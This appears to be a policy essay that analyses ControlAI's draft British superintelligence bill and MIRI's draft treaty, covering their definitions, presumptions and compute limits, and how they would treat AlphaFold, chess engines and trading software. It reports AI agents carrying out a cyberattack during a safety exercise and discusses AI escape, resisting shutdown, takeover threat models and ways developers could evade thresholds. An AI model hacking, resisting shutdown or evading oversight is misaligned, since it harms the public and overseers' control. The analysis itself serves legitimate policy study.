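- High-risk technology: designing, making, modifying or procuring technology that poses a substantial risk to the public, such as biological and nuclear weapons, or vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

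The draft bill defines manipulation most carefully. The ability has to be general, so an AI that could talk people into only one kind of harmful act would not have it. The definition also excludes persuading people to express an opinion when the European Convention on Human Rights protects that expression. The harm can be psychological, and the draft mentions psychotic conditions and sustained social isolation, probably because of concerns about companion chatbots.

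The money skill, by contrast, has no minimum. "Services" could include a month's server rental, so ordinary trading software might have the skill.

Each of the four skills counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". Under ControlAI's draft, a system still acts independently if a person's part is nominal, if the person only supplies access or resources or carries out the system's instructions, or if the person otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps.

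Suppose a security consultant uses an AI to explain error messages while she works out for herself how to break into a client's network. The AI isn't acting independently. If she types "get into this network" and the AI finds the weakness, writes the attack and carries it out, it probably is acting independently, because she chose the goal but none of the steps. The same goes for an AI that designs a pathogen and directs a technician to make it. The AI needs the technician to do the physical work, but he is following its instructions.

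The rule depends on what a system can do without a person in charge. A company couldn't avoid it by selling a product with a button that a human must press before each step, if the underlying model could manage without one. Some existing systems have at least one of the skills. For example, OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face during a safety exercise with nobody directing them.

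### Intent, recklessness and the presumption in section 8(2)

The main offences, in section 7 of the draft, cover people's actions, and it is not a crime for an AI to have a precursor skill. A person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence system or to "facilitate" its development, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Deliberately deploying or operating such a system is a separate offence. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would also have to order the model and the equipment involved to be destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence.

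The draft defines "facilitate" to include any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, which changes the scope of the intent offence. A laboratory that trained a model to hack better would be facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if it had no interest in superintelligence and its model was far from threatening the army. The laboratory could not argue in its defence that it meant well (for example, that it wanted to help companies find their own security holes), that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research.

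Recklessness covers people who have no such intention. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant's activities carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence or facilitating it. It would also have to prove that the defendant ignored the risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so.

The first of these would normally be very hard to prove, since experts disagree widely about how close any system is to superintelligence. Section 8(2) removes most of this difficulty by requiring the court to presume that the risk was substantial if the defendant's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill or had a material connection with one. The parties would then argue about test results on hacking or persuasion instead of the chance of creating superintelligence, which nobody can calculate.

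Even with the presumption, the prosecution would still have to prove that the defendant acted unreasonably. Section 8(3) again makes its task easier. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward hacking. If a developer failed to take a prescribed precaution, and the failure was materially connected to the risk, that would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

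Suppose a company trains a new model to write software. The company has no interest in hacking, but the model turns out to be much better at breaking into networks than the last one, because finding a flaw to fix it is much like finding one to exploit it. The court must presume a substantial risk. If the company had skipped the required filtering, it would probably be convicted. If it had taken every prescribed precaution, the court would consider how foreseeable the result was, whether the company had ignored warnings or test results, and what else the company had done to prevent the result. The draft gives credit only for preventing a superintelligence, so measures for containing one after its creation would not count in the company's favour.

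An individual employee would have a further defence only if she could show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. After the first set of test results, engineers at a company whose models kept getting better at hacking would find it hard to show that they could not reasonably have known.

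It is unclear whether a defendant can rebut the presumption in section 8(2). Section 8(3) applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", and because section 8(2) has no such phrase, a court might infer that its presumption is absolute. In that case a start-up with a weak model could not argue that its work posed no real risk of superintelligence. British judges are reluctant to read criminal statutes in ways that weaken the presumption of innocence, so they might well allow the argument anyway, but it would be better for the bill to settle the point.

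"Material improvement" causes a bigger problem. The draft defines the term only for section 13, which covers precautions, as an improvement that an expert in testing AI would consider a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. A court would probably use the same meaning for the offences, but it would still have to decide what to compare the system with. An engineer who fine-tunes an existing model can test it before and after. But a model trained from scratch starts with no skills, so on a literal reading any ability to hack would be a material improvement, even if better hacking models had been on sale for years. If the comparison is instead with the best system available, the presumption would be a serious risk only for the leading companies.

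General models also tend to improve at many things together. The draft accounts for this by requiring the prescribed precautions to cover harmless-looking abilities that are likely to carry over into precursor skills. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to publish their reasons for thinking that the precautions restrict no more than necessary. Even so, if improving a model's reasoning and programming reliably makes it better at hacking, the law could come close to forbidding any significant improvement in general-purpose AI.

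### Automated AI research as a banned objective

ControlAI's draft also bans work towards certain research goals, which it calls precursor accelerants. Section 6 requires the home secretary to specify automated AI research and development as one of them. This goal means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", from proposing hypotheses to designing and training new models. Under section 14, anyone who intentionally pursues this goal commits an offence and faces the same penalties as someone who develops superintelligence. The prosecution wouldn't need to show that the research succeeded or created any risk of superintelligence.

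This rule replaces the plan's rule against AIs improving AIs, and it depends on who makes the decisions rather than on whether the AI's role is "major". An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. An AI could write nearly all the code for a new model without breaking the rule, as long as people decided what to build and how.

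That answers the critic's question about coding assistants fairly well, but it makes evasion easier. A company could have an employee approve each stage of a project that an AI had planned from start to finish. For the precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" involvement by a person doesn't count, but Section 6 has no equivalent phrase. Judges might still insist on genuine approval, though a defendant facing life imprisonment would have a good argument that the statute required only a signature.

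The bill is stricter than the plan about using AI to design chips. Miotti said the plan would not cover this, but section 6 of the draft bill expressly includes the design, testing and manufacture of specialised hardware for AI. A chip company that let an AI run its design process could therefore commit a crime under the bill while complying with the plan.

### Why did the definition change?

ControlAI's page on the draft sets out the bill's aims but does not explain why it drops the comparison with humans. The most likely reason is that the bill's supporters were making a case about national security. Sobel argued on the PoliticsHome website that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and cited a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise it as a national security threat. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, objected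 that the government's AI Security Institute cannot protect the country because it only does research and tests companies' models on a voluntary basis. Ministers may also be more open to this argument than to others. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks.

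The new definition also has a legal advantage, because British courts and officials have long experience of judging threats to national security but none of judging whether a machine is more intelligent than humanity. It also avoids arguments about which humans and which tasks to use for comparison. It doesn't make superintelligence any easier to detect in advance, so the bill, like the plan, depends heavily on precursors.

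Under the plan, a developer that wanted to train a large model could apply for a licence and get an answer before it started. The draft bill has no licences and no FLOP threshold, so a developer could train a model of any size without permission, but it would learn only from the test results, and perhaps later from a jury, whether it had committed an offence. The prescribed precautions would give it some guidance, since following them would be strong evidence of care, though not a guarantee against prosecution. The bill would still require the home secretary to list computing power as a precursor resource, and designated suppliers would have to record who was using it, how much and, as far as they knew, for what.

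The bill also has no direct equivalent of the plan's rule against escape. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The ban on automated research covers self-improvement, but the four precursor skills do not include self-replication or resisting shutdown. The home secretary could add them later by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

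## How does MIRI's draft treaty define superintelligence?

MIRI's draft treaty, like the British bill, defines superintelligence by its consequences, but the harm it describes is far greater than damage to one country's security. Under Article II(2), artificial superintelligence is any AI whose cognitive performance is so far beyond that of humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" (full text in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Officials would rarely have to apply this definition, because the treaty also limits the computation used in training, and governments would presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

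### Two definitions in the same paper

The paper's introduction defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which is slightly stricter than the Statement's "essentially all". Scher and colleagues probably expect the same machines to meet both definitions, but a system could meet one and not the other.

Suppose an AI is far better than any scientist at designing viruses and far better than any general at planning how to make and release them, but writes worse novels than a good novelist. If its plan would work, the AI is superintelligent under Article II(2) but not under the introduction. An AI that clearly outthinks the best human at every task, but that the world's governments and armies could defeat by working together, meets only the introduction's definition. Only Article II would be binding, so the treaty would not count an AI smarter than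 every human as superintelligent unless it could also kill everyone.

The definition covers what an AI could do, whatever its goals, so an AI with no aim of harming anyone would still count if it had the ability. This fits the drafters' view that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what people want, a problem known as alignment. The definition also refers to superhuman cognition, which excludes crude doomsday machines such as a program wired to a nuclear arsenal.

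"Destruction" is less clear. The preamble refers to the deaths of all people, but the paper also warns about AI that permanently disempowers humanity. Read literally, Article II(2) would not cover an AI that could take over every government but not kill everyone, although the US bill's disempowerment clause would. The difference may not matter much in practice, since an AI in control of every government would have plenty of time to find a way to kill everyone.

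### The definition depends on humanity's defences

Whether a system could destroy humanity depends partly on what people have done to protect themselves. Suppose an AI could destroy humanity only with an engineered virus, and governments then built enough vaccine factories and air filters to stop any such virus. The same AI would no longer be superintelligent under the treaty, but it would become superintelligent again if governments later let the factories close. A developer therefore couldn't determine whether its model was superintelligent by examining the model alone.

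Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would protect humanity. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that defence is impractical. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in computer security, AI could be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody had prepared for. If they are right, better defences would seldom exclude a very capable system from the definition, but anyone applying the definition would still have to judge how good the defences were.

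Article II describes this as an operational definition. In science, that usually means a definition that specifies how to measure something, which Article II(2) doesn't do. The only direct test would be to let the AI try. Testers can safely check separate skills, such as breaking into a practice network, but the results are hard to interpret. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post to the treaty, notes that test results often don't carry over to real conditions and that testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless.

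### How the presumption works

Article II(2)(a) makes these judgements largely unnecessary. It requires governments to assume that AI development has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, has not explicitly authorised it.

The presumption concerns the developer's aim, not what the finished model can do. That aim is enough to breach the treaty, because Article I forbids countries to "seek to develop" superintelligence as well as to develop it. If a country trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit, without authorisation, the treaty would presume that the country was trying to build superintelligence, even if nobody believed the model could destroy humanity.

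According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the treaty from May 2026, Article XII would let members respond to credible evidence of an attempt with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. Article II doesn't explain how a country could rebut the presumption. A separate disputes procedure would give the country five days to answer an inquiry, and the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could arbitrate.

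The presumption in the British bill is weaker, because it covers only the size of the risk and leaves the prosecution to prove that the developer acted unreasonably. The treaty's presumption covers the developer's intent, so a government that had misunderstood the rules would look the same as one racing for superintelligence. The draft does make allowance for governments that act in good faith. If they discover an illegal training run, they must report and stop it, and the technical body can then decide whether it may resume.

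### The compute limits

Article IV sets these limits, which the technical body could later change:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training. The treaty also uses the term for any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

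In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate how much computation the training run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an official whitelist, and the technical body could pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities.

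The treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, and that two models near the frontier at the time, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had taken about four and five times as much computation. The treaty would prohibit all training above this limit, while ControlAI's plan would require a licence, and the US bill would pause development, only above 10^25 FLOP. MIRI points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of existing ships.

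Hardware rules support the limits. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can realistically perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second in training, so someone who stayed just within the hardware limit would need

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week,

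to reach the point where monitoring starts, and a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach the prohibited level. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might well notice it. It also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably detect clusters this small.

Neither Article II nor Article IV specifies whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could train a model for just under a week, stop, start again and claim that each stretch was a separate run below the monitoring threshold. Inspectors would presumably treat this as one long run, but a treaty that may lead to military strikes should be explicit about it.

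### Why computation and not capability?

The drafters would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. But as MIRI explains, developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. By contrast, a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. The number is also a rough guide to a model's cost and ability.

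Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a model's average error in guessing the next piece of text will fall with more computation. But nobody knows what level of error corresponds to the ability to destroy humanity. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have changed.

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and MIRI calls its 10^24 limit a "gamble". MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

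This is a good argument for a low limit, but it isn't a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^21. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where MIRI shared the post, thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day. The commenter concluded that no government could enforce a limit that low, and that a plan should not depend on enforcing it. The treaty's thresholds seem to be a compromise between danger and practicality. For instance, the monitoring threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

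### Stopping before AGI

The limits would also stop development long before any system met the treaty's definition. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such systems might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

They also have a practical reason. Their rules cover training but not inference, which is much harder to police. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but they would struggle to tell whether an existing model was answering harmless questions or inventing better algorithms. If a model that could do AI research already existed, governments would have to monitor how people used it, which would be far more intrusive.

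The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose this problem. That judgment is harder to defend now that the leading laboratories rely on their models for much more of their research. The treaty would let people keep using any model that existed when it took effect, so a delay might leave the most worrying models in use.

The treaty would prohibit training any new general model on the scale of the leading ones of 2025. Article II(2), read alone, suggests a narrower ban on machines that can kill everyone. When MIRI announced the draft, it acknowledged that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

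### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what once took

C × g^t operations.

Scher and colleagues set g at 3, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models built between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what previously took 9 × 10^24. A model trained at the legal limit would then match one trained with the earlier algorithms on nearly twice as much computation as gpt-oss-120B used.

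The hardware limit would weaken at the same rate. To keep the same control over what people could secretly train, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so after four or five years inspectors would have to worry about ordinary PCs. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, similarly argues that limits on computation would probably be unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

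A factor of three may be much too low. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the treaty, a member of the team looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the smallest amount of computation that any developer had needed to reach each level of ability. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the results were averaged. The post forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

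Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. The choice makes a great difference to how long the treaty's limits would last:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | Time until a 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run |
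|---|---|---|
| 3 times (treaty paper) | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10^26 | 2 years |
| 20 times (MIRI, December 2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 years |

The last column shows how soon a developer could train a model as capable as today's largest legal one without telling anyone. In November 2025, MIRI imagined that the treaty would take effect in one to two years. At a factor of 20 a year, most of the safety margin could be gone before the treaty took effect.

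These calculations assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under the treaty, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. If much of the measured progress came from building bigger models, a cap on their size would slow further progress.

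That would help the treaty, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most 10^18. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better data. Developers can get such data from larger models, whose outputs they can use to train smaller ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of the computation. The treaty would leave the largest existing models in use, so developers could keep training smaller models on their outputs.

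The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could block that approval.

### Restricted research and its exemption

If the treaty relied only on lowering its computation limits, they would eventually cover home computers, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that the limits would be useless.

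Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits;
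- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

Research on particular applications is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The treaty encourages such work and lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks among its examples. But researchers often can't tell in advance whether a method will turn out to be general. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application, and it became the basis of nearly every general model. Under Article VIII, their project might have started out exempt and later been banned. The treaty would at least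 let researchers ask the technical body for a ruling first, which ControlAI's draft bill would not.

The exemption covers research but doesn't lift the limits on training runs, so a laboratory could freely study drug discovery but would need special permission to train a drug-discovery model with more than 10^24 operations. Under Article IV(4), the technical body may grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director-general considers safe, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption that officials will approve runs in the middle band.

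Narrow systems depend on these carve-outs because the compute limits apply equally to a chatbot and a model of protein shapes. The treaty also defines AI very broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The drafters admit that this might include spellcheckers, but they chose broad wording so that researchers couldn't escape the treaty by switching to a method it didn't name. A spellchecker takes very little compute to train, so the broad definition should do little harm as long as the compute limits stay high enough.

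### What changed between versions

The version on the book's website dates from September 2025, two months before the paper. The definition of superintelligence is identical, and the presumption differs only in the name of the agency that authorises training. MIRI changed much of the rest:

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | International agency with a 15-member council | Coalition in which the US and China each have a veto |
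| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report; no reply within 30 days usually counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training methods | No whitelist | Whitelist above 10^22 FLOP |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body decides, subject to veto |
| Research on particular applications | No exemption | Permitted and encouraged |

The November version is stricter about training but more lenient about research. The September version restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so it could have restricted a technique that only made chatbots cheaper to run. It also restricted all research into AI other than machine learning. The November version restricts research into those other approaches only if they would materially advance towards superintelligence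 or undermine verification.

MIRI does not appear to have changed the definition or the limits since then. The 2026 conference version of the paper, by Scher and colleagues, repeats the thresholds and the factor of 3, and refers readers to the original for the treaty's text. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), a study from a MIRI fellowship, gives the same three thresholds. If efficiency has improved as fast as MIRI forecast in December 2025, a training run at the 10^24 limit can now achieve what took about 2 × 10^25 operations when the team chose that limit.

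## Would the definitions catch AlphaFold or a chess engine?

No proposal's central definition would catch AlphaFold, a chess engine or any other ordinary narrow system, but some of the rules around the definitions would. If the MIRI treaty had been in force, a Go program from 2017 would have needed official approval, and a large protein model would have been illegal without an exemption. The British bill could make it a crime to improve a program that trades shares.

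### Systems that beat people at one thing

Stockfish is a free chess engine that looks many moves ahead and uses a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Computer rating lists put it above 3,600 points, while the highest rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two scales don't match exactly. But under the formula behind chess ratings, a player who is 700 points weaker can expect to score

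1 ÷ (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017 points per game,

or fewer than two points in a hundred games.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. An earlier version had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

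AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 (2024) can generate new proteins, including one that glows green although it shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

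Trading software is a more ordinary commercial case. The fastest programs react to a price change in microseconds, while a person needs about a fifth of a second. But trading programs can also trade badly, and in 2012 a faulty one cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

Stockfish and AlphaFold are superhuman in different senses. Stockfish beats people at chess, which they can play unaided. Nobody predicts protein shapes in their head, so the relevant comparison for AlphaFold is with scientists using other software or laboratory equipment. The equipment can measure a shape more reliably than AlphaFold can predict it, though this may take months. AlphaFold therefore outperforms every individual at predicting protein shapes, but it doesn't outperform humanity as a whole at determining them.

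Even in Go, a rule about AI that outperforms "all humans" wouldn't, read strictly, have covered one of the leading engines. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat that engine in 14 of 15 games with a trick that another program had discovered. The engine would still have beaten almost any professional who didn't know the trick. A drafter would do better to specify typical results against strong players.

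### The central definitions spare them all

| Definition | Stockfish, AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold, ESM3 | Trading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: essentially all cognitive tasks | No: one game each | No: one branch of biology | No: one line of business |
| US summary of 3 September: a broad range of domains or tasks, or able to disempower humanity | No: one game each | No: several tasks, but closely related | No: narrow, and cannot plan a takeover |
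| US bill of 23 September, in Stan's paraphrase: most domains or tasks, or able to disempower or destroy humanity | No | No | No |
| *A Narrow Path*: a general range of tasks | No | No | No |
| British bill: serious damage to national security by overcoming human authorities | No: no means of doing damage | No: a prediction doesn't overcome anyone | Very unlikely: a crash could do damage, but not by defeating the police or government |
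| MIRI treaty: could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | No | No: neither makes such plans | No |

The looser definition in Hardin's press release, "most cognitive tasks", gives the same results as the Statement's.

The US summary of 3 September has the riskiest wording. Sanders and Casar refer to "domains or tasks", and a narrow system can do many tasks if each task is small. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. Those games might all belong to one domain, but a prosecutor could call them 60 tasks and argue that this is a broad range.

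DeepMind could fairly answer that no single trained system plays all 60 games, because it trained a separate copy of MuZero for each one. The phrase about systems that "can easily be modified" weakens that answer somewhat, since training another copy on another game takes computing power but no new idea. A court would probably still decide that playing a collection of games falls well short of human cognitive ability. Under the wording that Stan reports, there would be no argument for covering MuZero, because 60 games are nowhere near most of the things people do.

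The British bill has no exemption for narrow systems. Its sponsor, Sobel, clearly means to leave them alone. Pinsent Masons quotes Sobel telling Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", and that superintelligent AI would not be "a tool that we can leverage". But the draft protects such tools only through the definition in section 3, and its offences also cover work on precursor skills.

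### How much computation did they take to train?

The MIRI treaty limits training by the amount of computation, whatever the system is for. The first two figures below are estimates from Epoch AI's database, and the third comes from EvolutionaryScale.

| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Status under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
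| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |

Stockfish's network is tiny by comparison, and most trading models are probably small too.

Estimates of the computation used to train AlphaFold 2 differ. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), an essay by the Future of Life Institute's executive director, puts it at a 100,000th of GPT-4's total, or about 2 × 10^20 operations. But DeepMind used 128 processor cores for about eleven days, which at full speed could have performed about 7.5 × 10^21 operations. Aguirre's figure would mean that the cores ran at less than 3% of capacity, so Epoch AI's higher estimate is more plausible. AlphaFold 2 would not need approval under either estimate. AlphaFold 3 would need it if its training took just over three times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for AlphaFold 2.

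AlphaGo Zero's status depends on what counts as training. Its largest version played about 29 million games against itself. For each move it examined about 1,600 possible continuations, and each examination took its network roughly 3.4 × 10^10 operations. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the total is

29,000,000 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations.

Playing the games took nearly all of this computation. DeepMind adjusted the network using 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions from those games, which took only about 6 × 10^20 operations. AlphaGo Zero would have needed no approval if only this step counted, but Scher and colleagues include "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, so the larger figure applies. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could do an enormous amount of training and report only a small fraction of it.

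DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to try a new method, so inspectors would also have had to refuse the run until the method was on the treaty's whitelist.

A similar engine would no longer need approval. In 2019 David Wu reported that his Go engine, KataGo, had needed about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's total by 50 gives about 6 × 10^21, which is below the monitoring threshold. The treaty would therefore have restricted AlphaGo Zero but not later engines that needed less computation. This is harmless for Go, but the same thing could happen with more dangerous abilities.

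### Would the treaty ban a protein model?

Training ESM3 took 7% more computation than the treaty's upper limit, a margin smaller than the likely error in many estimates of training computation. If EvolutionaryScale had used 10% less computation, it would have needed approval instead of a carve-out. Without a carve-out, EvolutionaryScale, which designs fluorescent proteins, would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence.

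EvolutionaryScale would have a reasonable case for a carve-out, since Scher and colleagues name medical technology as a suitable field. The developer of a Go program of the same size would have a weaker case, and the United States or China could veto a carve-out for either.

The treaty would let people keep using the existing ESM3, but a drug company could train it further with at most 10^23 operations, about a tenth of the amount used to train it originally.

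That is a heavy burden for a model that nobody thinks could take over the world, but there is a case for imposing it at first. ESM3 is a large transformer that learns to fill in missing parts of sequences, much as chatbots learn from text. If protein models were automatically exempt, a developer could try to evade the rules by calling a general model a protein model. Under the treaty, the developer must instead show officials its code and data before getting an exemption. This seems reasonable if officials decide quickly and vetoes are rare. If decisions take months, the treaty will slow down the kind of research that Scher and colleagues say they want to encourage.

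The other thresholds are too high to affect any of these systems. ControlAI's training licence and the US bill's pause both start at more than nine times ESM3's total. But *A Narrow Path* would also license large data centres, and this could have affected AlphaGo Zero. Its training took about 40 days, or 3.5 million seconds, so the average speed was

3.2 × 10^23 ÷ (3.5 × 10^6) ≈ 9 × 10^16 operations per second,

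just below the licence threshold of 10^17. Chips rarely run at full capacity, so the data centre could almost certainly go faster than that. DeepMind would have needed a licence for the building, though not for the program.

Taken literally, the rule in ControlAI's plan against AIs improving AIs would forbid the way AlphaGo Zero and Stockfish were trained. Each version of AlphaGo Zero produced the games from which the next version learned, and Stockfish's network learns from positions that another engine, Leela Chess Zero, has evaluated. ControlAI is worried about an AI that designs better AIs with nobody in control of where this leads. But DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaGo Zero's whole training process and knew that it could only lead to better Go, so the rule needs an exception for training of this kind.

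The US bill's list of precursor characteristics is more likely to affect protein models than its definition of superintelligence. Roll Call's description of the list includes the capacity to help design biological weapons, and mentions no requirement that a system design them alone or be good at anything else. AlphaFold could in principle help a scientist with a toxin as well as with a vaccine.

### Does trading software acquire money independently?

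The British bill has no computation threshold, so it would not restrict AlphaGo Zero. It might restrict trading software, because one of the bill's four precursor skills is acquiring money independently.

ControlAI's draft requires only that an AI control enough assets to pay for something like a server or an employee. A market-making program, which continually offers to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices, controls far more than that. It would meet the requirement even though it has no way to spend the money on servers or staff.

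Whether the program acts independently is harder to decide. Someone has to open an account and put money into it, but the draft's test would count only meaningful control over the important steps. If a fund manager decides to buy a million shares and software splits the order into small pieces, the manager has made the main decision. With a market-making program, people choose the market and set limits on losses, while the software chooses every trade.

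A firm would argue that these limits and an off switch give it meaningful control, which is plausible if the firm is well run. A prosecutor would answer that nobody can direct thousands of trades a second, and might point out that Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its own trading program in 2012.

The firm could also argue that its program isn't an AI system, because it doesn't adapt as the draft's definition requires. Software that follows fixed rules would probably fall outside this definition, while a program that keeps learning from market data would probably meet it. Many programs are in between. For example, a firm may train a model on past prices and then leave it unchanged, so it responds to new prices in ways nobody wrote down but learns nothing more.

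The firm's best argument is probably that an improvement in a precursor skill counts only if it is a sign of approaching superintelligence, and nobody would regard a slightly more profitable market-making program as one. But the draft requires the home secretary to list the money skill, which suggests that Parliament would already have decided that the skill qualifies in any kind of program. The drafters also excluded narrow systems from the manipulation skill but not from the money skill, so a court might infer that they meant to include specialised trading programs.

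If the firm lost these arguments, the result would be absurd. A London firm that retrains its software to make more money intends to improve the software's ability to obtain assets. If the improvement is material, then under the draft this work counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, an offence punishable by up to life in prison. The requirement to keep burdens proportionate wouldn't help, because it applies to the precautions ministers prescribe and not to this offence.

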